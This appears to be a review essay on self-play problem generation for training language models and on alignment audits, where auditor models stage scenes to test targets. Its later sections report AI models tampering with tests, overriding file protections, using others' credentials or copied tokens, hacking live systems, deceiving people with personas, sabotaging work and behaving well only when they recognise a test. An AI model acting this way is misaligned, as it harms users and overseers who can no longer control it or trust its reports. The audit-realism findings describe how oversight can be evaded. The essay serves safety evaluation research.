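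Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single language model as both generator and target. In one type of task, the model writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program, and the model then has to predict the output without running it. Python supplies the answer, so the model can set problems that it can't solve. In The Token Games, by contrast, a generator lost its turn if it couldn't supply a working solution. With p as the target's solve rate over several attempts, the generator's reward is

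0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and otherwise 1 − p

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics, where no program checks the answers. They started the generator and the target as two copies of one model and trained them in turn:

1. The generator writes questions, and the frozen target answers each one ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the answer key, and p is the share of answers that match it.
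3. The generator trains on the reward 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
4. The generator then writes 8,000 new questions, and Huang and colleagues keep those for which three to seven of the target's ten answers match the key.
5. The target trains on these questions, and the cycle starts again.

The generator needs only black-box access to the target, but it uses 80,000 of the target's answers to choose the questions for one round of the target's training.

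### Three problems under the four rules

Suppose the target attempts three problems ten times each, solving the first zero times, the second five times and the third all ten times. For asymmetric self-play, suppose also that Alice needs 10 steps for each task, Bob needs 10 steps for each success, and the limit is again 100 steps. For PAIRED, a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The table gives the generator's average reward without R-Zero's repetition penalty.

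| Rule | Solved 0% of the time | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 100% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric self-play | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| PAIRED, if the second solver can solve all three | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PAIRED, if nobody can solve the first problem | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Asymmetric self-play favours problems that the target never solves, and so does PAIRED if a second solver can solve them. Both methods have separate evidence that these problems are solvable. Absolute Zero doesn't, so it treats them as impossible and favours problems that the target sometimes solves.

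Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to problems that the target hardly ever solves, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9. The same problem would earn 0.2 in R-Zero if all ten answers were different, because the most common answer would then have a share of only 10%.

R-Zero's reward for the unsolved problem depends on how much the wrong answers agree, because p measures agreement, not correctness. If all ten wrong answers are different, the reward is 0.2. If five of them agree, it is 1, the same as for a good problem of medium difficulty, so an ambiguous question that splits the target's answers can earn the full reward. If all ten agree, the reward is 0. A tester would especially want to find this last kind of problem, because the target is wrong every time and its answers show no sign of uncertainty.

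Rewarding a generator most for unsolved problems can be safe if a separate check shows that the problems are valid. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to find information with a search engine. The generator starts from a known answer, searches for facts connected with it and writes a question. The target first tries to answer from the documents the generator found, mixed with some irrelevant ones. If it succeeds, the question counts as valid, and the target then has to answer it by doing its own search. The generator's reward is 1 − p, even for questions the target never gets right.

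Some newer methods try to measure a problem's usefulness for training more directly than by solve rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) calculates how training on a problem would change the target's weights, and rewards the generator if that change points in the same direction as the change from training on a set of reference problems. This requires white-box access to the target and, in the coding experiments, outside problems with known solutions. Whoever chose those outside problems therefore partly decides what is worth learning.

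### What happens as training continues

Absolute Zero raised benchmark scores at every model size that Zhao and colleagues compared, by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. Because the generator and target increased in size together, these results don't show what a generator smaller than its target would have achieved.

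The generator also wrote harder questions as training went on. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this by giving 800 of Absolute Zero's questions from different stages of training to the trained 7-billion-parameter model and a comparison model without that training.

R-Zero's generator improved in the same sense. A fixed version of the target, saved after 15 training steps, answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. But the answer keys became less accurate. Huang and colleagues compared the keys for 200 questions from each round with GPT-4o's answers, and 79% matched in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Some of the mismatches may be GPT-4o's own mistakes, which are also more likely on harder questions.

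Each round adds 15 training steps. The next table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter target over four rounds. Google's Gemini judged the answer keys. The last two columns are for a version of R-Zero in which a single model both writes and solves the problems.

| Training steps | Maths score, two models | Correct answer keys, two models | Maths score, single model | Correct answer keys, single model |
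|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The target scored 42.6 before training, so most of the gain came in the first round. With two models, the score peaked in the third round and then fell by 2.6 points. Smaller targets peaked earlier, after 15 steps for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and after 30 for one with 1.7 billion.

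Wrong answer keys may contribute to the decline, but they don't explain when it begins. The smallest model began to decline after a round in which 70.6% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its keys were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it generated also makes its output less varied and reinforces its biases.

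The single model did worse throughout, perhaps because it was overconfident about its own questions. *PopuLoRA* (2026) found that when one model acted as both generator and target, it settled on problems it could solve almost every time. Giving each role its own trainable weights prevented this, even with only one of each.

Human examples can also keep a generator from drifting. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the generator a few human-written problems while it writes its own. The target then trains on medium-difficulty problems, both human-written and generated.

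### Freezing the generator while the target improves

If a generator stays fixed while the target keeps learning, the target's capability lead grows. Several experiments show how this affects the generator's problems.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried a version of Alice that moved at random along a corridor with 25 positions. This helped at first because Bob got easy tasks. Later it held Bob back, because thirty random steps left and right typically end only four or five positions from the start, so Bob never had to practise a long walk. When Alice could learn, the tasks became longer as Bob improved.

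Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with a version whose generator was not trained to write questions. The untrained generator raised the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter target from 42.6 to 45.0, and the trained one raised it to 49.9. For an 8-billion-parameter target, the score rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with the untrained generator and to 53.7 with the trained one. The untrained generator produced about a third of the full gain for the smaller target and about two-thirds for the larger one.

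*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also reports that freezing the generator consistently lowered the target's results across models and benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the questions no longer getting harder or more varied, so the target soon has little left to learn from them. In Lu and colleagues' search experiment, the target's success rate on a frozen generator's questions levelled off at about 90%. Training the generator as well led to better results.

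When the target answers 90% of a generator's questions correctly, the generator is of little further use for training, but it can still help a developer find the target's faults. The target fails one question in ten, which is more than most of the weaker puzzle writers in The Token Games achieved against strong opponents. These failures would need checking, because once the target can answer most of the sound questions, a larger share of its failures may come from flawed ones.

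None of these experiments isolates the effect of a generator's ability. A frozen generator falls behind the target in ability, but it also stops adapting to the target's mistakes, and either could explain the weaker results. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes a method that could help separate the two. It keeps the generator frozen, makes altered versions of its questions, and uses R-Zero's reward to select those that suit the current target, so the questions can still adapt.

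### Generators smaller than the model they teach

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test by keeping the target the same and changing the size of the generator, using Google's Gemma 2 models. The generator rewrites problems from a set of 7,500 human-written ones and supplies an intended answer to each new problem. The 9-billion-parameter target attempts each new problem 16 times. *SPARQ* keeps a problem if between 10% and 90% of the attempts match the intended answer, and trains the target on its own matching solutions.

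The target started at 38% on a test of competition mathematics. Problems from a generator with 2 billion parameters raised its score by about 5 points. A 9-billion-parameter generator added another 2.5 points, and a 27-billion-parameter one a further 1.5. The smallest generator, less than a quarter of the target's size, thus produced more than half of the total gain.

Sorting the weak generator's problems required the target model. Even with the largest generator, the target never reached the intended answer to most of the problems, and about 80,000 of 320,000 passed the filter.

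Basing new problems on the hardest remaining ones did not help either. When Havrilla and colleagues kept replacing the original problems with the hardest new ones, the target ended up scoring lower than when they always started from the human-written set. They suspect that problems with faulty intended answers looked hard, stayed in the pool and produced more faulty problems.

*SwS* (2025) reports that a generally weaker model can write the answer keys for a stronger one. The stronger model rarely reaches the same wrong answer as the weaker one, so a problem with a wrong key usually has a solve rate near zero, and the filter removes it. The stronger model improved after training on the remaining problems.

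This filter also removes valid problems that the target always gets wrong, so it makes a weak generator safe to learn from by discarding the generator's hardest tests. A developer looking for the target's faults would need someone else to separate the hard problems from the invalid ones in the discarded set.

### Do smaller models write better instructions?

Hui, Zhao and colleagues found in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) that a smaller generator can be better than a larger one. They started with simple requests, mathematics problems and coding tasks, and had a model rewrite each one to be more complex. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 as generators, then the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2. A separate 72-billion-parameter model answered all the rewritten instructions, so the quality of the answers did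 not depend on the size of the generator.

Hui and colleagues then trained six small models on each set of instructions and tested them on following instructions, mathematics and programming. Across both families of generators, models trained on the smaller generator's instructions scored higher in 81 of 96 comparisons. A Llama 3.1 student with 8 billion parameters, for instance, scored 67.1% on school mathematics with the smaller Llama generator and 64.2% with the larger one. The 96 comparisons are not independent, because half of them come from four ways of scoring the same test.

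They attribute the result to the greater variety of the smaller model's rewritten instructions. The larger model usually puts a higher probability on its most likely next word, so its instructions resemble each other more. Another model also rated the smaller model's instructions as harder.

The smaller generator could also make its instructions too hard. After three rounds of rewriting, the judging model rated nearly 70% of its general instructions "very hard". Students trained on that round's instructions became worse at following instructions and at programming, though their mathematics scores held up. Very small students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, also followed instructions slightly less well when trained on the smaller generator's instructions than on the larger one's.

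This is good evidence that a generator's size is a poor guide to how useful its instructions are for training. It is weaker evidence about tests, because Hui and colleagues measured what students learned from the instructions, not how often a strong model failed them. The generators also started from existing instructions, and a much larger model wrote the answers. Most of the students were about the same size as the smaller generators, but the smaller generator's instructions also usually gave better results in a further comparison that included students with up to 72 billion parameters.

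SPARQ's results conflict with this, since larger generators helped more. The reason may be that the two studies get their answers from different sources. In SPARQ, the generator has to supply an intended answer, and a wrong one usually wastes the problem. In Hui and colleagues' experiment, the large model supplies the answer, so the generator can write problems that it couldn't answer itself. In the contests between models, solving ability also mattered somewhat less when a separate checker could correct the answer. But the two studies also used different subjects and different models, and nobody has changed only the source of the answers.

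*QueST* (2025) supports using a small model to write problems and a strong one to answer them, though it doesn't compare problem writers of different sizes. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to write difficult programming problems produced 100,000 of them, and a 235-billion-parameter model answered them. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the results did better than other models of similar size. When 112,000 human-written problems were added to its training data, it performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. After that training, the student was almost certainly a better programmer than the 14-billion-parameter model.

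### Tests that get old and tests that were never hard

A fixed set of problems has to stay useful for longer than a training batch, but a new kind of target model can make it obsolete within months. In August 2018, Rowan Zellers and colleagues released SWAG, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each question describes a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and asks which of four endings is most plausible. One ending is real, and a language model wrote the other three.

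Zellers and colleagues used a procedure called adversarial filtering to make the wrong endings hard to spot. They generated many wrong endings for each scene, trained simple classifiers to tell them from the real ones, replaced the ones the classifiers caught easily, and repeated the process. The best model they tested on the finished questions scored 59%, while people scored 88%. Two months later, Google's BERT scored 86%.

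BERT was detecting a recognisable style in the machine-written endings, which the weaker classifiers had missed, and had not suddenly acquired common sense. When Zellers and colleagues later removed the scenes and gave it only the four endings, it still got about 75% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

For HellaSwag, released in 2019, the group used OpenAI's first GPT model as a stronger generator and BERT itself as the filter. People scored over 95% on the new questions, and BERT scored 47%. The stronger filter would not have been enough on its own, because SWAG's original generator produced too few convincing endings to choose from. When BERT filtered that generator's endings, its accuracy settled at about 75%. With GPT's endings, its accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing.

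Filtering can only select from what a generator can write. This limit is especially strict for SWAG, where any sign that a machine wrote an ending reveals that it is wrong. A mathematics problem can be clumsily written and still be hard, which may be why SPARQ got useful problems from a much weaker generator.

HellaSwag stayed hard for longer, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95% on it in 2023. GPT-4 was given only ten worked examples, while BERT had trained on tens of thousands of the questions. This suggests GPT-4 had much more of the ability HellaSwag was meant to measure, although the questions had been public for years and some may have been in its training data.

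A test gets old when later models acquire the ability it measures, which earlier models failed it for lacking. This is mostly what happened to HellaSwag. If models can pass a test by a shortcut, without that ability, and earlier models failed only because they missed the shortcut, the test was never hard in the intended sense. This was largely true of SWAG, even though the best models of the time answered two-fifths of its questions wrong.

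A developer can look for shortcuts before releasing a test by hiding the essential part of each question and seeing whether scores fall to the level of guessing. The result depends on how strong the model taking the test is. SWAG's own classifiers would have found much less than BERT did. Running the same generator against the new target may produce fresh problems for a while if the test is only old, but if it has a shortcut, more questions from that generator will probably have it too.

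## Audits of released models, and targets that notice the test

Developers want to know how a model behaves when it could get away with behaving badly, for example whether it lies to users or changes files they told it to leave alone. A model that recognises such a test may behave well only because it is being tested. This problem doesn't arise with a mathematics problem, which is just as hard for a model that knows it is taking a test.

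Developers call tests of this kind alignment audits and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Other models do most of the auditing. One widely used tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Its generator is a language model called the auditor, and its checker is another model called the judge.

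### One audit, step by step

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used Petri to see whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheats when it can't complete a coding task. One of their audits works like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation in plain English. Here it describes a database library with a real bug and a failing test. The test also contains a condition that no change to the code could satisfy.
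2. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, describes the tools it can use, and sends the first message as the user. The message asks the target to fix the code without changing the tests.
3. The target tries to open a file. No file exists, so the auditor invents the contents. This continues for up to 60 turns, with the auditor playing the user, the file system and every program the target runs. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
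4. The judge reads the transcript and decides whether the target tampered with the tests. Tampering doesn't count if the user permitted it or demanded a pass at any cost.

The auditor has only black-box access, though the judge can often read some of the target's reasoning. Petri's standard judge scores each transcript on dozens of scales, such as deception and flattery. Researchers then read the transcripts with the worst scores.

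### Auditors weaker than their targets

The auditor is often the weaker model, because developers audit each new model with the ones they already have. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors, and the targets included the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each auditor ran 181 seed instructions on each target, and three judges scored every transcript.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second tool, which measures how often a target shows one chosen behaviour. The paper used Claude Opus 4.1 to test 16 models, again including Opus 4.5. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

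A cheap auditor can find failures in leading models. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had DeepSeek V4-Flash audit Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and its own larger sibling, DeepSeek V4 Pro. They put each target into three situations 100 times:

- The user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and the target should not change anything.
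- The target has to upload code, but its own login fails and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file.
- The target has to edit a file that is protected against changes.

The target overstepped in 1% to 94% of audits, depending on the model and the situation. Each model was the worst in one situation. Kimi K3 treated questions as requests for changes about twice as often as the next model. It also sometimes got around the file protection even when the project's instructions expressly prohibited this, while the other two models stopped entirely. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, had reported that the model was too proactive.

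Here the auditor only had to describe an ordinary situation in which the targets already tended to do too much, so it didn't have to outwit them. The fuzz program similarly relied on mistakes that programmers had already made.

Few researchers have compared auditors of different strength on the same target. Gupta and colleagues had four models act as auditors and run the same scenarios on targets with planted quirks. One quirk was growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the target with this quirk scored only about one point higher than the ordinary target on a ten-point scale. With the other auditors, the difference was about six points. Opus 4.1 was the best at exposing the quirks overall, but GPT-5 was better at simulating technical environments.

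Kissane and colleagues compared a small auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a large one, Opus 4.5, on three routine coding tasks. The larger model's audits looked more realistic on all three. The comparison covers too few models to relate the number of failures found to the capability gap, which Panfilov and colleagues did for red-teaming.

*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that when existing auditors have to play a malicious user, they either refuse or fail to get the target to do harm, which makes the target look safer than it is.

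### Agreement with human reviewers

Gupta and colleagues checked their judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Sonnet 4.5's had a rank correlation of 0.75. Bloom also distinguished nine of ten models with planted quirks from ordinary ones. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

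Judging some kinds of behaviour takes a strong model. Ahlqvist or a colleague rated 65 transcripts by how clearly the target had expressed that it suspected it was being tested, in most cases without knowing which model was which.

Claude Opus 5's scores correlated at 0.82 with these ratings, while GPT-5.4's correlated at only 0.25 and were almost two points too low on average. Yet GPT-5.4 solved the largest share of puzzles in The Token Games, so a good solver can be a poor judge of behaviour. At least one judge had flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the comparison can't reveal suspicion that every judge missed.

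### Why a convincing scene is hard to stage

In most kinds of testing, repetition helps a weak generator because one success in a thousand tries is enough, but in a staged scene a single slip can be enough for the target to notice the test. If each of the auditor's turns has an independent 5% chance of containing a noticeable slip, a 30-turn audit has a 21% chance of containing no slips, and a 60-turn audit has a 5% chance.

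The target also has the easier task. The auditor has to invent a whole software project, keep it consistent, and work out what each program would print. The target only has to notice that one file contradicts another, and it can open files that the auditor never planned for.

Researchers use the realism win rate to measure how convincing an audit is. They show a model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and ask which looks more real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%.

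Kissane and colleagues measured an average win rate of 4.6% when Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the model comparing the transcripts. Even with no capability gap, the model was far better at recognizing staged scenarios than at creating convincing ones.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used Opus 4.7 to audit three targets, and a copy of each target compared the transcripts. The win rate was 66% for Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. When Sonnet 4.6 audited itself in their main experiment, the win rate was 10%, so using the stronger Opus 4.7 as the auditor made little difference. The two experiments used slightly different seed instructions and settings, but the target's strength mattered much more than the auditor's.

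These percentages are rough. Menon found that judges rate a transcript as more realistic when it comes second in the pair. Win rates also implied more realism than the scores the same judges gave single transcripts, by 4 to 7 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45 points for Sonnet 4.5. The percentages also depend on the choice of real transcripts, because Sonnet 4.5 tends to mistake real conversations about harmful subjects for tests.

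### How often models notice

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting spontaneous remarks gives a minimum for how often it recognises tests. Asking the model directly whether something is a test gives a figure closer to the maximum, because the question prompts it to look for clues.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models estimate how likely each was to be a test. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for random guessing. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

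Models used to remark only rarely, without prompting, that they suspected a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls first seeing such remarks in about 1% or 2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and reports a later figure of 20.6%. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits.

Models sometimes mistake genuine requests for tests. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests that real users had written, the models' reasoning mentioned a test in about 1% of cases.

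Test recognition also makes models harder to compare. If a new model matches its predecessor's score on a set of alignment tests but recognises more of the tests, the two may still not behave equally well in use.

### Making audits more realistic

One remedy, used in Petri 2.0, is to have a separate model check each of the auditor's messages and send back any that look implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions to include more background and less obvious temptations. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested. But some targets then missed the temptation, so the audit no longer tested how they would respond to it.

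Other remedies draw realistic material from elsewhere, so the auditor has less to invent. The table shows how they changed the realism win rate. The percentages are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different judges and different real transcripts.

| Remedy | Study | Auditor | Target | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system prompts, tools and code | Kissane and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
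| Criticism from a copy of the target | Ahlqvist and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Criticism from a copy of the target | Ahlqvist and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Criticism from a copy of the target | Ahlqvist and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Running the target inside real coding software | Ahlqvist and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
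| Running the target inside real coding software | Ahlqvist and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Continuing a real coding session | Lim and Neo | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Three models | 29% | 42% |

In the second remedy, the auditor drafts its next message, a copy of the target identifies whatever looks artificial, and the auditor revises the draft. The copy then picks the more convincing version. A weaker auditor can therefore use the target's ability to spot flaws, much as the generator in Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem uses the target's ability to solve formulas.

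Drafting more messages without criticism barely improved realism. Repeated criticism helped much more, and 16 rounds raised the win rate against Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 34%. A weak auditor therefore can't make up for its limits just by writing more drafts, because they tend to share the same flaws.

With this method, audits can drift from their purpose, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism mentioned the audit's specific aim in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The method also gives a copy of the target some influence over the target's own audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model tried to exploit this, but they did not investigate it.

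Lim and Neo's auditor had the least to invent because it picked up a real coding session partway through and continued it for at most three exchanges. The resulting transcripts won 42% of their comparisons, and the original, untouched sessions won 43%. In 900 audits, the target raised the possibility of a test five times and never stated outright that it was in one. A scan of 100 untouched sessions flagged one.

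This is good evidence that a weak auditor can maintain a scene that real people created. It does not show that the scene would convince the targets, because the judge came from the same model family as the auditor and may have missed things that a stronger model would detect. The judge also had only a short invented passage to find in a mostly real transcript.

OpenAI has tested new models without an auditor by having them respond to conversations that real users had begun with earlier models. The new models suspected a test about as often as in real use. This method covers only situations that have already come up, and outside researchers rarely have access to the conversations.

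Some scenarios look artificial no matter how good their details are. When Kissane and colleagues threatened a target with shutdown and gave it a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero even with real system prompts and tools. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools raised it to 19.3%. A shutdown threat is easy to write, but one that the target believes is real may be as hard to produce as a hash collision.

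### Whether realism changes behaviour

More realistic audits do not always find more failures. In Kissane and colleagues' coding audits, Sonnet 4.5 tampered with tests at about the same rate before and after the realism win rate rose to 32.8%. They note that a model might change its behaviour only when almost certain the situation is real.

In Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, criticism from a copy of the target had different effects on different targets. Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a dubious request or belief in 19 of nearly 150 transcripts, up from 4. In one of the original audits, a user recited a dozen myths about nutrition along with insults, and Sonnet 4.6 corrected them all. In the more realistic version, a sympathetic user objected once, and Sonnet 4.6 dropped the most likely explanation. GPT-5.5 took drastic action on its own initiative in 5 transcripts, down from 13, mainly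 because the realistic audits put less pressure on it.

The targets' suspicion may explain part of these changes, but the requests also became subtler. Artificial audits can provoke failures that would be rare in ordinary use. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

A model that suspects a test may also behave worse, if it concludes that no real person will be harmed. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples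 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers were not yet sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

According to Axios, the models tried to slip harmful code into a publicly developed software project and invented online personas to deceive people. Testers could look for the cause of such an attack by replaying it and telling the model that its target is a real, unrelated person. If the model attacked just as often, that would be evidence against the idea that it attacked only because it thought nobody was real, though the model might not believe the testers.

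A replay with a newer model could be harder to interpret. If that model attacked less often and said more often that it was in a test, the two rates alone could not show whether it had become better behaved or had held back because it recognised the test.

### What an audit can miss

An audit can prove that a failure exists, but audits that find none only put an upper limit on how often the target fails. By a rule of thumb, 300 clean audits put the failure rate below about 1%, so a target that receives a million similar requests a day could still fail thousands of times a day. That limit applies to real use only if the target behaves the same way there as in the audits, and more audits of the same kind cannot test whether it does.

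In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) estimated how much an audit misses by training three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixing them with two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman then had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were which.

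Bowman classified all five models correctly, but Petri's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had elicited clear sabotage from the other two, and the judge had usually flagged it in individual transcripts. But the harmless versions also misbehaved erratically, so averaging the scores hid the evidence. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

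Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide their behaviour or to recognise tests, so the result is weak evidence about a model that does either. In one transcript, a saboteur considered whether it was in a test and then correctly refused an unauthorised request. Its actions looked like good behaviour, and only its written reasoning revealed its goal of sabotage.

Developers also monitor real use, which doesn't require staged tests. Lim and Neo describe a case reported by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job running. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, and only if somebody searches the right records. In July 2026, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside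 systems during cybersecurity tests. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. When Anthropic searched that set in August, it found a fourth case, from January.
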